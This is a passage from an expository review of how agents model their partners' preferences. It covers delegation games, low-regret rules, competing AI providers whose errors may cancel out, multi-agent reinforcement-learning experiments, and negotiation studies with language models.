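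Sourbut and colleagues find that small failings can be just as damaging in delegation games. In some games, every equilibrium gives all the players their favourite outcome, but slightly imperfect responses can leave them close to their worst. In others, the agents serve their principals perfectly and have almost identical preferences, yet the only equilibrium gives nearly the worst possible outcome.

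To check the theory, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the bound became looser. Because the payoffs were random, the results are weak evidence of how often real agents would face the harmful cases.

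They also found that alignment is much easier to estimate from data than capability is. To judge how capable agents are, an observer has to know what they could have achieved, and agents that always play the same way may never show it.

### Rules that need no partner model

An agent can also limit its losses with a rule that uses only its own payoffs and its partner's past moves. Many such rules aim for low regret, which is the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned from the best single action, if the partner's moves had been the same:

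$$\text{regret}_i = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)\right].$$

Here $a_i^t$ is the agent's own action in round $t$, and $a_{-i}^t$ is its partner's. Suppose an agent in the two-agent example defects for 100 rounds against a partner that cooperates in 60 of them. It earns $60 \times 3 + 40 \times 2 = 260$, but would have earned $60 \times 4 + 40 \times 1 = 280$ by cooperating in every round, so its regret is 20. Against a partner with a fixed strategy, an agent with low regret does almost as well as if it had known that strategy from the start.

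Low regret isn't enough for cooperation. If both agents always defect, neither has any regret, because cooperating against a defector would have given it a lower payoff. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, therefore call an agent socially intelligent only if it also does well with agents of its own kind. The pair's payoffs must come close to those of a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both agents. In the two-agent example, this means mutual cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so two agents that always defect would meet the requirement. (The paper calls the low-regret requirement "consistency", which is unrelated to preference consistency.)

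Loftin and colleagues show that a simple fallback rule meets both requirements. The agent plays its part in an agreed equilibrium until its regret reaches a limit, then switches to a learning method that keeps regret low. With a limit of 10 in the two-agent example, an agent would stop cooperating with a constant defector after ten rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, this would lower its average score by a hundredth of a point per round. Two agents with this rule would cooperate throughout, whatever each believed about the other's preferences.

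They still need to agree on an equilibrium in advance, and this version of the theory assumes that everyone knows the payoffs. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) make the payoffs private in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*. Members of a population might then begin with a handshake, a series of moves that reveals what each of them wants, and then play the equilibrium their convention prescribes for those preferences.

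An outsider that doesn't know the handshake can fail to cooperate with such agents even though they are all socially intelligent. With two actions and a five-round handshake, the two agents' moves can combine in 1,024 ways. If all of these are equally likely and the outsider guesses when it meets one it hasn't seen, it would still fail about 48 per cent of the time after studying half of them. If it then mistakes one type of partner for another, the partner's loss can be as large as the payoffs allow.

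As a remedy, the 2024 paper proposes imitating members of the population just long enough to reach a good outcome, then committing to a strategy that makes it worthwhile for the partner to continue. In the two-agent example, the outsider would copy the handshake and then keep cooperating. A partner with low regret would cooperate too, since that gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3.

This requires much less data than imitating the population for the whole game. The upper bound on the error includes a factor of $N^{2(\tilde{T}+1)}$, where $N$ is the number of actions and $\tilde{T}$ the number of rounds the outsider imitates. With two actions, the factor is 4,096 for five rounds and more than $10^{60}$ for a hundred. But the outsider learns from records that include each agent's true preferences, and it may not be able to get such records.

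*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) applies the same ideas to AI assistants. In its hypothetical example, a team leader named Alice has an assistant that keeps allocating work unfairly. Her colleagues stop telling it about their personal constraints, and it never learned to ask because people in its training data seldom withheld such information. The example shows why partners need to tolerate mistakes. Agents that cooperate well with each other but are free to respond to strangers in any way could punish a newcomer for the rest of the game after one wrong move.

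*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner in a repeated game, even if each partner is certain to cooperate with some fixed strategy. The agent might have to find that strategy without making a move that permanently changes the partner's behaviour.

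### When errors cancel out

An agent that takes advice from several others may do well even if none of them shares its preferences. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who consults AI models from competing providers before making a decision. For example, suppose a doctor who values treatment X at 0.6 and treatment Y at 0.5 consults models from two drug companies. The company that makes X values the doctor's choice of X at 0.8 and of Y at 0.3, while the company that makes Y values them at 0.4 and 0.7. Both companies are biased, but their values average to 0.6 for X and 0.5 for Y, the same as the doctor's.

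The result requires only that some weighted average of the providers' utilities $U_i$ be close to the user's utility $u$ for every action $a$ and state of the world $y$:

$$\left|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon,$$

where the weights $w_i$ are not negative and add up to 1, and $c$ is any constant. Suppose the user tries all the models and then picks the best one. In any Nash equilibrium among the providers, the user then gets within $2\varepsilon$ of what a perfectly aligned model would have provided.

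If the user were getting less than that, any provider could win the user by offering the model that a perfectly aligned provider would have offered. No provider gains from this switch in equilibrium, so each likes the current outcome at least as much as the one that model would produce. The weighted average of their utilities is therefore at least as high under the current outcome. Since that average is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's own utility, the user can't be more than $2\varepsilon$ worse off than with the aligned model.

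The user doesn't need to know the weights or what any provider wants. But the user must judge the models correctly, and the providers must find an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute. The providers must also commit to their models in advance, as they roughly do when they release a model with fixed weights. The result covers advisers who want to influence someone else's decision, so it would not help the agents in the two-agent example, who each choose their own action.

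Collina and colleagues suggest that a suitable average could arise by chance if every developer tries to match the user's preferences and makes independent errors that average zero. With 10 actions and 10 states, the simple average of 415 models' utilities would then be within 0.1 of the user's utility for every combination of action and state, with at least 95 per cent probability.

Adding models may not help if their errors are correlated. When independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 of them has a standard deviation of 0.02. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of 0.14, and more models would barely reduce it. Changing the weights can't remove a bias that all the models share. If they all overvalued X relative to Y by 0.3, every weighted average would too. $\varepsilon$ could then be no smaller than 0.15, so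 the guarantee would allow the user to lose 0.3.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The questions had right answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about how models misjudge preferences, but it makes it hard to assume that their errors are independent.

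Collina and colleagues' experiments also suggest that errors don't cancel automatically. They gave one language model 100 rewordings of the same instructions and had each version rate films. The simple average of these ratings was further from the average human rating than the best single version was. But the best weighted average had a squared error about 71 per cent lower than the best single version for films, and about 52 per cent lower for 1,000 ethical scenarios. In simulated markets with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees.

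A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), considers many users with different preferences. A similar condition protects everyone if providers can tailor their models to each user, but if each provider must offer the same model to all, there can be equilibria in which nobody learns anything useful. A provider might withhold information that would help every user because it dislikes what some of them would do with it.

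### Whether agents need accurate preferences

Sourbut and colleagues argue that good outcomes generally require both alignment and capability, for individual agents and for the group. Collina and colleagues show that a user can do well even when no provider is aligned. The two results are compatible because in a delegation game the misaligned agent acts, whereas in the market the user acts and can reject a bad model.

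The argument for modelling a partner's preferences accurately is that predictions may fail when circumstances change. An agent that has only seen its partner defect can't tell from that what the partner would do if it could trust someone. The misspecification theorems strengthen this argument by showing that an observer can fit behaviour well and still get the preferences badly wrong. The counterargument is that knowing a partner's preferences isn't enough to predict its behaviour either, and that a low-regret rule protects the agent whatever its partner wants.

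However, these rules often depend on a designer, a dataset or a competitor for information about preferences, which makes up for the agent's lack of a correct partner model. The fallback rule leads to mutual cooperation in the two-agent example only because whoever chose the convention knew that both agents would like it. The imitating outsider learns from records of what other agents wanted, and the competing providers need to know which model would win the user.

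Low-regret rules seem best suited to encounters that repeat often and in which mistakes do little harm. An agent that has to decide once where to send the only shipment after an earthquake can't learn by trial and error. If its task is to meet the recipients' needs, it has to know what they want, and not only predict how they will behave, in order to judge whether it has succeeded.

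## Simulations of learning agents

In a simulation, the experimenters write each agent's reward function, so they can compare an agent's model of its partner with the partner's actual reward function, or deliberately make the model wrong. This would be much harder with people, whose preferences researchers can only estimate. But simulated preferences are usually very simple, such as a liking for coins of one colour. In many studies all the agents also have the same preferences, so an agent that assumes its partner shares its preferences is guaranteed to be right.

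### Two ways to build a partner model

A learning agent can model its partner by reusing its own policy or by training a separate model on the partner's behaviour. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) takes the first approach. Each agent chooses its moves with a neural network that takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at its partner's goal. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the partner's position, with the two goals swapped, and adjusts the guess so that the network becomes more likely to choose the move the partner made.

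In one test, two agents share a grid with 12 coins, four in each of three colours. Each agent has a secret colour. If the two colours differ, both agents receive

$$R = n_1^2 + n_2^2 - n_3^2$$

at the end, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of coins they collected between them in their own two colours, and $n_3$ is the number in the remaining colour. Collecting every coin would earn $16 + 16 - 16 = 16$, while leaving the third colour alone would earn 32, so each agent gains from working out the other's colour. Agents that reused their own network earned more than agents with no partner model, and more than agents with a separate network that predicted the partner's moves.

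The agent assumes only that its partner would pursue a goal in the way it would itself. The partner's goal can differ from its own, so this is not projection. However, the agent can consider only goals from a fixed list, as Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a separate observer network on the behaviour of many agents with different reward functions, without giving it those functions. One part of the network summarised an agent's past episodes, another summarised the current one, and a third used both summaries to predict the agent's next action and which objects it would pick up. The observer could form predictions about a new agent from a few observations. It could infer the goals of agents that planned their moves,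 and its predictions allowed for agents having false beliefs about where things were. But each of these agents acted alone, so none had to account for another agent's objectives.

*ToMCAT* (2025) extends this design to teams, with a single model that predicts several types of teammate from the viewpoints of different types of observer. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) addresses the further complication that an agent may tidy up because it likes tidying or because it likes helping the others. The method treats an agent's total reward as a weighted sum of its own rewards and the other agent's, and infers both the weight and the rewards.

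### Judging others by one's own rewards

An agent can also judge another's situation using what it has learned about which situations are good or bad for itself. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, put an agent on a grid where it can smash a vat to free a trapped person. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, loses 0.01 for every step and gets nothing for a rescue. It can also get trapped in a vat, and it learns how badly it would do at various made-up tasks from inside one. An extra reward term applies these estimates to the person's position, which works because being trapped is bad for both of them. In a layout where the rescue required a detour, the agent freed the person in 99.8 per cent of episodes with this term and in none without it.

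Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use the same idea to get groups of agents to cooperate. Many earlier methods added a term for the others' rewards to each agent's objective, so the agents had to see those rewards. Mohamed and colleagues hide them. During training, agent $i$ sees what agent $j$ observes and does, but not $j$'s reward. It fits a model $f_i$ to its own rewards and applies it to $j$'s experience:

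$$\hat{r}_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j),$$

where $o_j$ and $o'_j$ are $j$'s observations before and after the action $a_j$. The estimate is the reward that $i$ would have received in $j$'s place. This is how Vickrey's observer judges another person's income, and it breaks the identity axiom whenever the two agents rank outcomes differently. In the main experiments they don't, because every agent has the same reward function.

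The agents use these estimates in one of three social preferences. A benevolent agent gains when the others' average outcome improves. An agent with a social value orientation weighs its own outcome against the others' in a fixed ratio. An inequity-averse agent is penalized whenever it is ahead of or behind the others. The social term can go into the agent's reward or into the training step that determines how strongly to reinforce each action. Mohamed and colleagues chose the settings using a few trial runs, then trained every group from scratch with eight random seeds not used in those runs.

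In the first of three games, Escape Room, an agent receives a reward of $-1$ for pulling a lever. If at least three of the five agents pull it in the same step, a door opens and each agent at the door receives 10, so the group can earn at most $2 \times 10 - 3 = 17$. Agents with no social preference never learned to pull the lever. Benevolent agents earned 17 when they saw the true rewards and 15.75 on average when they relied on their own reward models.

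In Clean Up, agents get 1 for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing unless somebody cleans the river, which earns nothing.

| Agents in Clean Up | Group's return | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| No social preference | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent, own reward model, used in the reward | 1,512 | 0 |
| Benevolent, own reward model, used in the training step | 1,286 | 83 |
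| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, own reward model with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

The most productive group split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning. The group in the bottom row shared the apples and the work almost equally.

The benevolent agents that used estimates of the others' rewards in their own reward divided the apples as badly as those that saw the true rewards. The inequity-averse agents in the bottom row used estimates too, but they also had a look-ahead, which credits a partner with what it can expect to earn as well as what it has earned. Without the look-ahead, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it. The look-ahead doubled this group's harvest, so the group would otherwise have eaten fewer apples than the inequity-averse agents that saw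 the true rewards and had no look-ahead. These results therefore do not show that estimating the others' rewards works better than seeing them.

The true rewards were more useful in Commons Harvest, where seven agents must leave enough apples on the trees for more to grow. Benevolent agents ate 657 apples when they saw the true rewards, but a single agent ate about 560 of them. When they used their own reward models, they ate 416, about twice as many as agents with no social preference. The reward models were also weakest here because agents could fine each other 50 points with a beam, and this large penalty dominated what the models learned.

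Even a good reward model didn't guarantee cooperation. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view in Clean Up to its surroundings, the estimated rewards still correlated at 0.98 or higher with the true ones, but the inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead ate nothing. The look-ahead relied on the partner's view, which often showed a part of the map that the agent had not learned to judge from the partner's position. Adding the same look-ahead to agents that saw the true rewards cut their harvest from 573 apples to none.

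Escape Room had a different problem, because the same agents paid for the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running record of who had been ahead, which spread the cost but lowered the group's earnings by about a quarter. Each of the five agents now pulled the lever in the first step with a probability of about 0.35, and exactly three pulled it 18 per cent of the time, which is what independent choices would produce:

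$$10 \times 0.35^3 \times 0.65^2 \approx 0.18.$$

Replacing the agents' estimates with a shared record of true returns made almost no difference. As in HiLo, the agents couldn't work out from everyone's payoffs who should do what on a given occasion.

### A partner model that is wrong by construction

To test unequal rewards, Mohamed and colleagues gave two of the five agents in Clean Up a reward of 2 per apple and left the other three at 1. However much data it has, an agent that gets 1 will assume that a high-value partner also gets 1 per apple. The high-value agents wrongly assume that the other three get 2. All the groups kept the settings chosen for equal rewards.

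| Social preference | Poorest agent's return, true rewards | Poorest agent's return, own reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 101 |
| Social value orientation | 16 | 121 |
| Inequity aversion | 117 | 224 |

Groups that relied on their own reward models earned about as much in total as groups that saw the true rewards, and divided it more evenly. The two kinds of group again differed in more than their information, so the comparison doesn't show that the wrong estimates caused this, but they clearly didn't ruin cooperation.

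No group took the difference in value into account. To equalize earnings, a group would have had to leave more apples to the agents that got 1 for each, and to maximize the total, it would have had to leave more to the agents that got 2. Instead, the high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and earned about twice as much, even in groups that saw the true rewards. Having the wrong model therefore did not make the results worse than having the right information. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a better test would use agents with a strong aversion to earning more than others, which would respond to the gap in value if they could see it.

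The error was also mild. Apples are the only source of reward the paper describes in Clean Up, so doubling their value multiplies an agent's whole reward function by 2 without changing any of its rankings. The agents' partner models therefore still met the standard of preference consistency, and were wrong only about how much one agent gained compared with another.

A reversed ranking would be much more dangerous. Suppose an agent can give its partner an apple at some loss to itself, and cares equally about both of them. If it thinks the apple is worth 1 to the partner when it is really worth 2, it makes the wrong choice only when its own loss would be between 1 and 2. But if the partner dislikes apples and loses 1 for each, the agent will still hand one over whenever its own loss is below 1, and the partner will be worse off every time. The more the agent cares about its partner, the more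 it will sacrifice to do this.

Mohamed and colleagues didn't test a reversed ranking. They acknowledge that a model of an agent's own reward doesn't work for partners that are rewarded for different events. They suggest that an agent could start from its own reward model and correct it with inverse reinforcement learning.

### Predicting a partner without caring about it

A partner model doesn't determine what an agent does with it. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separate prediction from concern in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 5 and leaves it with 0. The agents use active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy.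 Here that means the highest expected payoff, plus a bonus for learning about the partner in some versions. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the partner's payoff counts:

$$G(a) = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}}(a) + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}(a),$$

where each $G$ on the right is an expected payoff with its sign reversed.

The agents know each other's payoffs, so they cannot be wrong about the game. Some also learn from their partner's moves how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates and how much it cares about them. Albarracin and colleagues ran each pairing 25 times, for 100 rounds each time. Pairs with $\lambda = 0$ never settled into cooperation, whether or not they learned about each other. Pairs with $\lambda = 0.6$ that learned in the same way cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds.

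The payoffs make this result almost inevitable. Defection is dominant for an agent with $\lambda = 0$ that considers only the current round, so no prediction gives it a reason to cooperate. With $\lambda = 0.6$, cooperating is worth 3 whatever the partner does, while defecting is worth 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Prediction can change the choice only when $\lambda$ is between 0.2 and 0.4. In runs with a partner whose $\lambda$ was 0.7, learning about the partner made the most difference when the agent's $\lambda$ was 0.4, raising mutual cooperation from 46.9 to 52.8 per cent.

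Prediction matters more to an agent that plans ahead. Against tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's last move, an agent with $\lambda = 0.3$ cooperated in 47 per cent of rounds when it considered only the current round, and in about 95 per cent when it considered two. Even a selfish agent that considers two rounds should cooperate with tit-for-tat. If tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, cooperating and then defecting earns $3 + 5 = 8$, while defecting twice earns $5 + 1 = 6$. An agent that repeats this calculation every round will keep putting off its defection. Albarracin and colleagues compared their selfish and caring agents only with one-round planning, so they haven't ruled out that prediction without concern can produce cooperation.

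An agent that cares about its partner can be exploited if the partner doesn't care in return. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with $\lambda = 0.6$ predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, earning nothing while its partner earned 5 per round. More accurate predictions wouldn't help this agent, because its design doesn't let it care less about a partner that exploits it. Albarracin and colleagues propose letting $\lambda$ depend on how much the partner seems to care in return. An agent would then need a good estimate of its partner's concern, since underestimating it could end cooperation between two agents that both prefer to cooperate.

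The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a hard case for the view that understanding leads to cooperation, because each side really wants to exploit the other. In the earlier two-agent example, both agents like mutual cooperation best, and selfish agents could reach it if they predicted each other correctly.

### When modelling others improves performance

Agents that want the same thing may still need to model each other. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with an example in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Both want Bob to guess the number, but he has to learn which letter Alice uses for each number.

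The main experiments use Overcooked, a game in which two cooks deliver soup together. The method groups training partners by how well they work with one another, trains a specialist to work with each group, and infers a new partner's intentions to decide which specialist should play. With ten training partners and ten new ones, it matched or beat a single policy trained with every training partner. This held in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they couldn't. In the hardest kitchen, the method's advantage grew as the training pool expanded from 5 partners to 75. Replacing the 44 kinds of intention, such as picking up an onion from the pile, with six basic actions lowered performance only slightly.

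Knowing an opponent's goal can also help in competition, but only under some conditions. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, had two agents compete for food on a grid where each could see only two or five cells around it. One version of the learner had a model that predicted which food its opponent was heading for. The table shows how many more pieces this version collected than the other when both had trained well. These results are from a map with seven scattered pieces of food, where equally good players would get 3.5 each.

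| Opponent | Sees two cells | Sees five cells |
|---|---|---|
| The one it trained against | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| A new one that also looked for food | +0.31 | +0.52 |
| One that tracked the learner to block it | +0.12 | +0.02 |

The model helped little against the tracker because the tracker's goal depended on where the learner was going, which the learner already knew. On a map with more closely packed food, the model's advantage was at most 0.23 pieces in every setting where the learner without a model had trained well, because losing one piece mattered little when another was nearby. These averages come from only three training runs per setting, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

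Petran and Edelkamp also blanked out the predictions after training. Against the familiar opponent, with a view of two cells, the learner's harvest then fell from 3.33 pieces to 2.23, less than that of a learner with no model. The fall may overstate the value of the predictions, since the learner had never received a blank input in training. In settings where training was less stable, learners trained with the model kept an advantage even without its predictions. The model had helped them learn a better policy that no longer required predicting where the opponent was going.

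What an agent should model also depends on the game. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared different ways of representing an opponent's intentions in simplified poker, a predator-and-prey game, a food-gathering game and football. A method that models the opponent's next action and current observation did well at poker, where a hand lasts only two or three moves, but did poorly in the predator-and-prey and food-gathering games. A method that predicts future states of the game did well in the food-gathering game, but in one version of the predator-and-prey game it did worse than an agent with no opponent model.

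Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues combine four kinds of prediction in an agent that learns how much weight to give each. Their agent matched or beat the others in most settings, with the clearest gains when opponents differed most from one another. In two of the four games, the component that predicted the agent's own future rewards had the most influence. A simple classifier could identify the opponent from this component far more often than chance, although the component had not been trained to represent what the opponent wanted. An agent that learns only to score well may therefore learn a detailed model of how its partner affects it but no usable ranking of what the partner prefers.

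## Negotiation experiments with language models

Researchers who test language models can set each agent's preferences, as in the simulations, but they can also ask an agent what it thinks its partner wants. Most of these tests use negotiations over several issues at once.

### Why negotiation is a good test

When a buyer and a seller negotiate only over price, each knows that the other wants the price to move in the opposite direction. They don't know each other's limits, but every price between those limits is Pareto optimal, meaning that any other price would help one side only by hurting the other. In a negotiation over several issues, neither side knows which issues matter most to the other, so they can agree on a deal when a different one would have been better for both.

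Suppose a customer and a supplier must agree on a delivery date and a warranty, and want opposite things on both. Getting its way on delivery is worth 40 points to the customer and 10 to the supplier, while getting its way on the warranty is worth 10 to the customer and 40 to the supplier. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 25 points. If each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 40. An experimenter who wrote both sets of preferences can score any deal they reach, as well as each side's beliefs about the other's preferences.

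In *Mind or Message*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 40 negotiations of this kind, about job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation has five issues with five options each, which makes $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible deals. Each side has a private table that divides 100 points among the issues. Two issues matter more to one side than to the other, as in the example. A third matters equally to both sides, but they want opposite things, and a fourth matters little to either. Both sides want the same option on the fifth, the compatible issue.

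Li and colleagues had two unnamed families of language models negotiate these scenarios in 160 pairs. Each family played each side of every scenario twice, once instructed to describe its priorities truthfully and once allowed to misrepresent them. A single model, also unnamed, then read the fixed transcripts and reported what each negotiator's partner wanted. The researchers asked for nine versions of this report for each of the 320 negotiators, or 2,880 in all, changing one thing at a time while keeping the evidence about the partner the same.

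### Deals that waste shared interests

The pairs reached a deal 96.2 per cent of the time, after about six turns on average. But only one deal in 154 (0.7 per cent) was Pareto optimal. The average deal lost 20.5 per cent of the joint value available, and 76.6 per cent of deals missed the option that both sides liked best on the compatible issue.

For comparison, Li and colleagues calculated what would happen if the two sides picked at random from the deals both would accept.

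| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deals |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Shared best option missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The agents recovered a little joint value, but on the other two measures they did no better than chance. Dishonesty explains little of this, since pairs told to be truthful lost 19.5 per cent of the joint value and pairs free to mislead lost 21.6 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

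Pareto optimality is a strict standard, because a deal that falls short by a single point fails it. The compatible issue, on which both agents prefer the same option, is more revealing. An agent can get that option without modelling its partner, since it can just ask and the partner has no reason to object. It can lose the option by offering to give it up in the mistaken belief that this would please the partner.

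### What the agents thought their partners wanted

When the reader answered as one of the negotiators, it identified the partner's top priority correctly 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess among five issues. Kendall's rank correlation between its ranking of the partner's priorities and the true ranking averaged 0.491, so it put about three quarters of the pairs of issues in the right order. It recognised the compatible issue only 36.9 per cent of the time. Its estimates of the lowest score the partner would accept were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale.

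These figures come from a lenient test of preference consistency, because the reader didn't have to say which option the partner preferred on each issue. A reader could rank the issues correctly, with the start date of a job third, but think the partner wants to start late when it wants to start early. It would then reverse the partner's preference between any two deals that differed only in the start date.

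On a scale from 0 to 1, the reader's confidence averaged 0.537 when the reader was right about the top priority and 0.520 when it was wrong, so an agent couldn't use that confidence to decide when to ask its partner for more information.

Li and colleagues also asked the reader what the partner believed the negotiator's top priority was. Its answer matched the belief reported from the partner's side 72.5 per cent of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. They conclude that the agents are much better at following the conversation than at inferring the preferences behind it. However, the same model gave both answers after reading the same transcript, so the answers may have matched because it misread the conversation the same way twice. Two different models might agree less.

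The reader also tended to overestimate how well the partner understood the negotiator. In 68.8 per cent of cases it concluded that the partner had identified the negotiator's top priority, but partners had done so in only 51.2 per cent. An agent that makes this mistake may see no reason to explain what it wants.

### Testing for projection

To test for projection, Li and colleagues gave the same transcript to a reader in the role of an outside observer with its own stake in similar deals. They then changed only the observer's point table. (If they had changed a negotiator's table instead, the negotiator's earlier offers might have stopped making sense.)

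| Reader | Partner's top priority correct | Compatible issue recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiator | 51.2% | 36.9% |
| Observer, before the change | 53.8% | 35.0% |
| Observer with the partner's priorities | 66.6% | 34.1% |
| Observer with the inverse priorities | 51.6% | 35.3% |

Accuracy was 15 points higher when the observer's priorities matched the partner's, because an observer that attributed its own priorities to the partner was then correct by coincidence. If the observer had relied only on the transcript, its answers would not have depended on its own priorities. If it sometimes copied its own top priority and otherwise judged from the transcript, copying about 15 per cent of the time would produce this gap. The reinforcement learners that judged others by their own rewards were designed to do so, but nobody had instructed this observer to attribute its priorities to the partner.

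The reader can't have formed its models mainly by projection. The two sides have different top priorities in every scenario, so a reader that always projected its own priorities onto its partner would never have identified the partner's top priority. The experiment doesn't show how accurate a reader with no stake in the negotiation would be, since every reader had its own point table.

Other changes had less effect. Rewriting the partner's messages in an assertive tone instead of an accommodating one raised accuracy from 47.2 to 52.5 per cent, perhaps because firm statements made the partner's priorities clearer. Describing the partner as senior or junior did not change accuracy about its top priority, though the senior label slightly raised the reader's estimate of the lowest score the partner would accept.

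Projection, which Li and colleagues link to the poor deals, probably doesn't explain the missed compatible issues. On those issues the partner wants the same thing, so an agent that projected would have been right. The observer also recognised the compatible issue about equally often whether or not its priorities matched the partner's. The agents seem to have also assumed conflict where there was none.

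### People also assume conflict

In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) found that a substantial number of human negotiators also didn't notice when their interests were completely compatible with the other side's, and settled for worse deals as a result. This error appeared to be unrelated to another common one, the belief that the two sides are dividing a fixed total. Negotiators who learned the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned them late.

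*Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017), a teaching article, describes a simulation by Thompson with eight issues, two of them compatible, meaning that both sides preferred the same option. In 39 per cent of pairs, people failed to agree on that option for at least one of the two. Even those who did agree on it often thought they had beaten the other side. The language models missed their one compatible issue about twice as often, although the people had two chances to fail. The comparison is rough because the scenarios and instructions differed.

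*They saw a negotiation* found in experiments that nonpartisan human observers were more likely than the negotiators to detect compatible interests. In Li and colleagues' audit, the observer did no better than the negotiator, but it had a point table and so wasn't neutral. Removing the table would show whether language models also benefit from neutrality.

### Knowing what a partner wants and using it

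A more accurate partner model doesn't necessarily lead to a better deal. Li and colleagues divided the pairs by the accuracy of their partner models. The more accurate half captured the shared option on the compatible issue in 26.7 per cent of deals, compared with 18.8 per cent for the less accurate half, but the two halves lost almost the same amount of joint value (20.0 and 21.3 per cent). The researchers measured accuracy only after each negotiation, so they can't tell whether it caused the difference on the compatible issue.

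In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery. They varied what the agents knew beforehand, giving some a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The table shows the results of 100 negotiations in each condition, scored so that 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

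| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When the seller was told what the buyer wanted, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The buyer's gain is too large to be likely by chance, but the seller's loss could be due to chance. Informed agents often identified the other side's priorities correctly and early in their written reasoning, but the sellers used this knowledge to offer the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. The final price depended much more on the first price that either side mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiments with another model, DeepSeek-R1.

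Making each agent state what it would give up and what it wanted in return before every offer brought the deals no closer to Pareto optimality. Telling both agents each other's priorities did help, and reduced the average distance from the nearest Pareto-optimal deal from 0.084 to 0.053. Accurate partner models therefore helped the pair reach more efficient deals, even though they didn't give an advantage to the agent that held them.

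*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent fails because it misjudges its partner or because it acts badly on what it knows. The partner is a simulated negotiator with a hidden price limit, level of urgency and bargaining style. The agent negotiates first without help, then with the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to these traits, and then with the traits themselves. Suppose it captures 50 per cent of the available gain without help, 60 with the probabilities and 65 with the traits, while the best possible strategy captures 80. It then loses 10 percentage points to poor inference, 5 to unavoidable uncertainty and 15 to poor use of correct information. The study tested 13 models from major developers. The leading ones nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but differed in how accurate their beliefs about the partner were and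 in how much they gained.

### Inferring preferences and predicting actions

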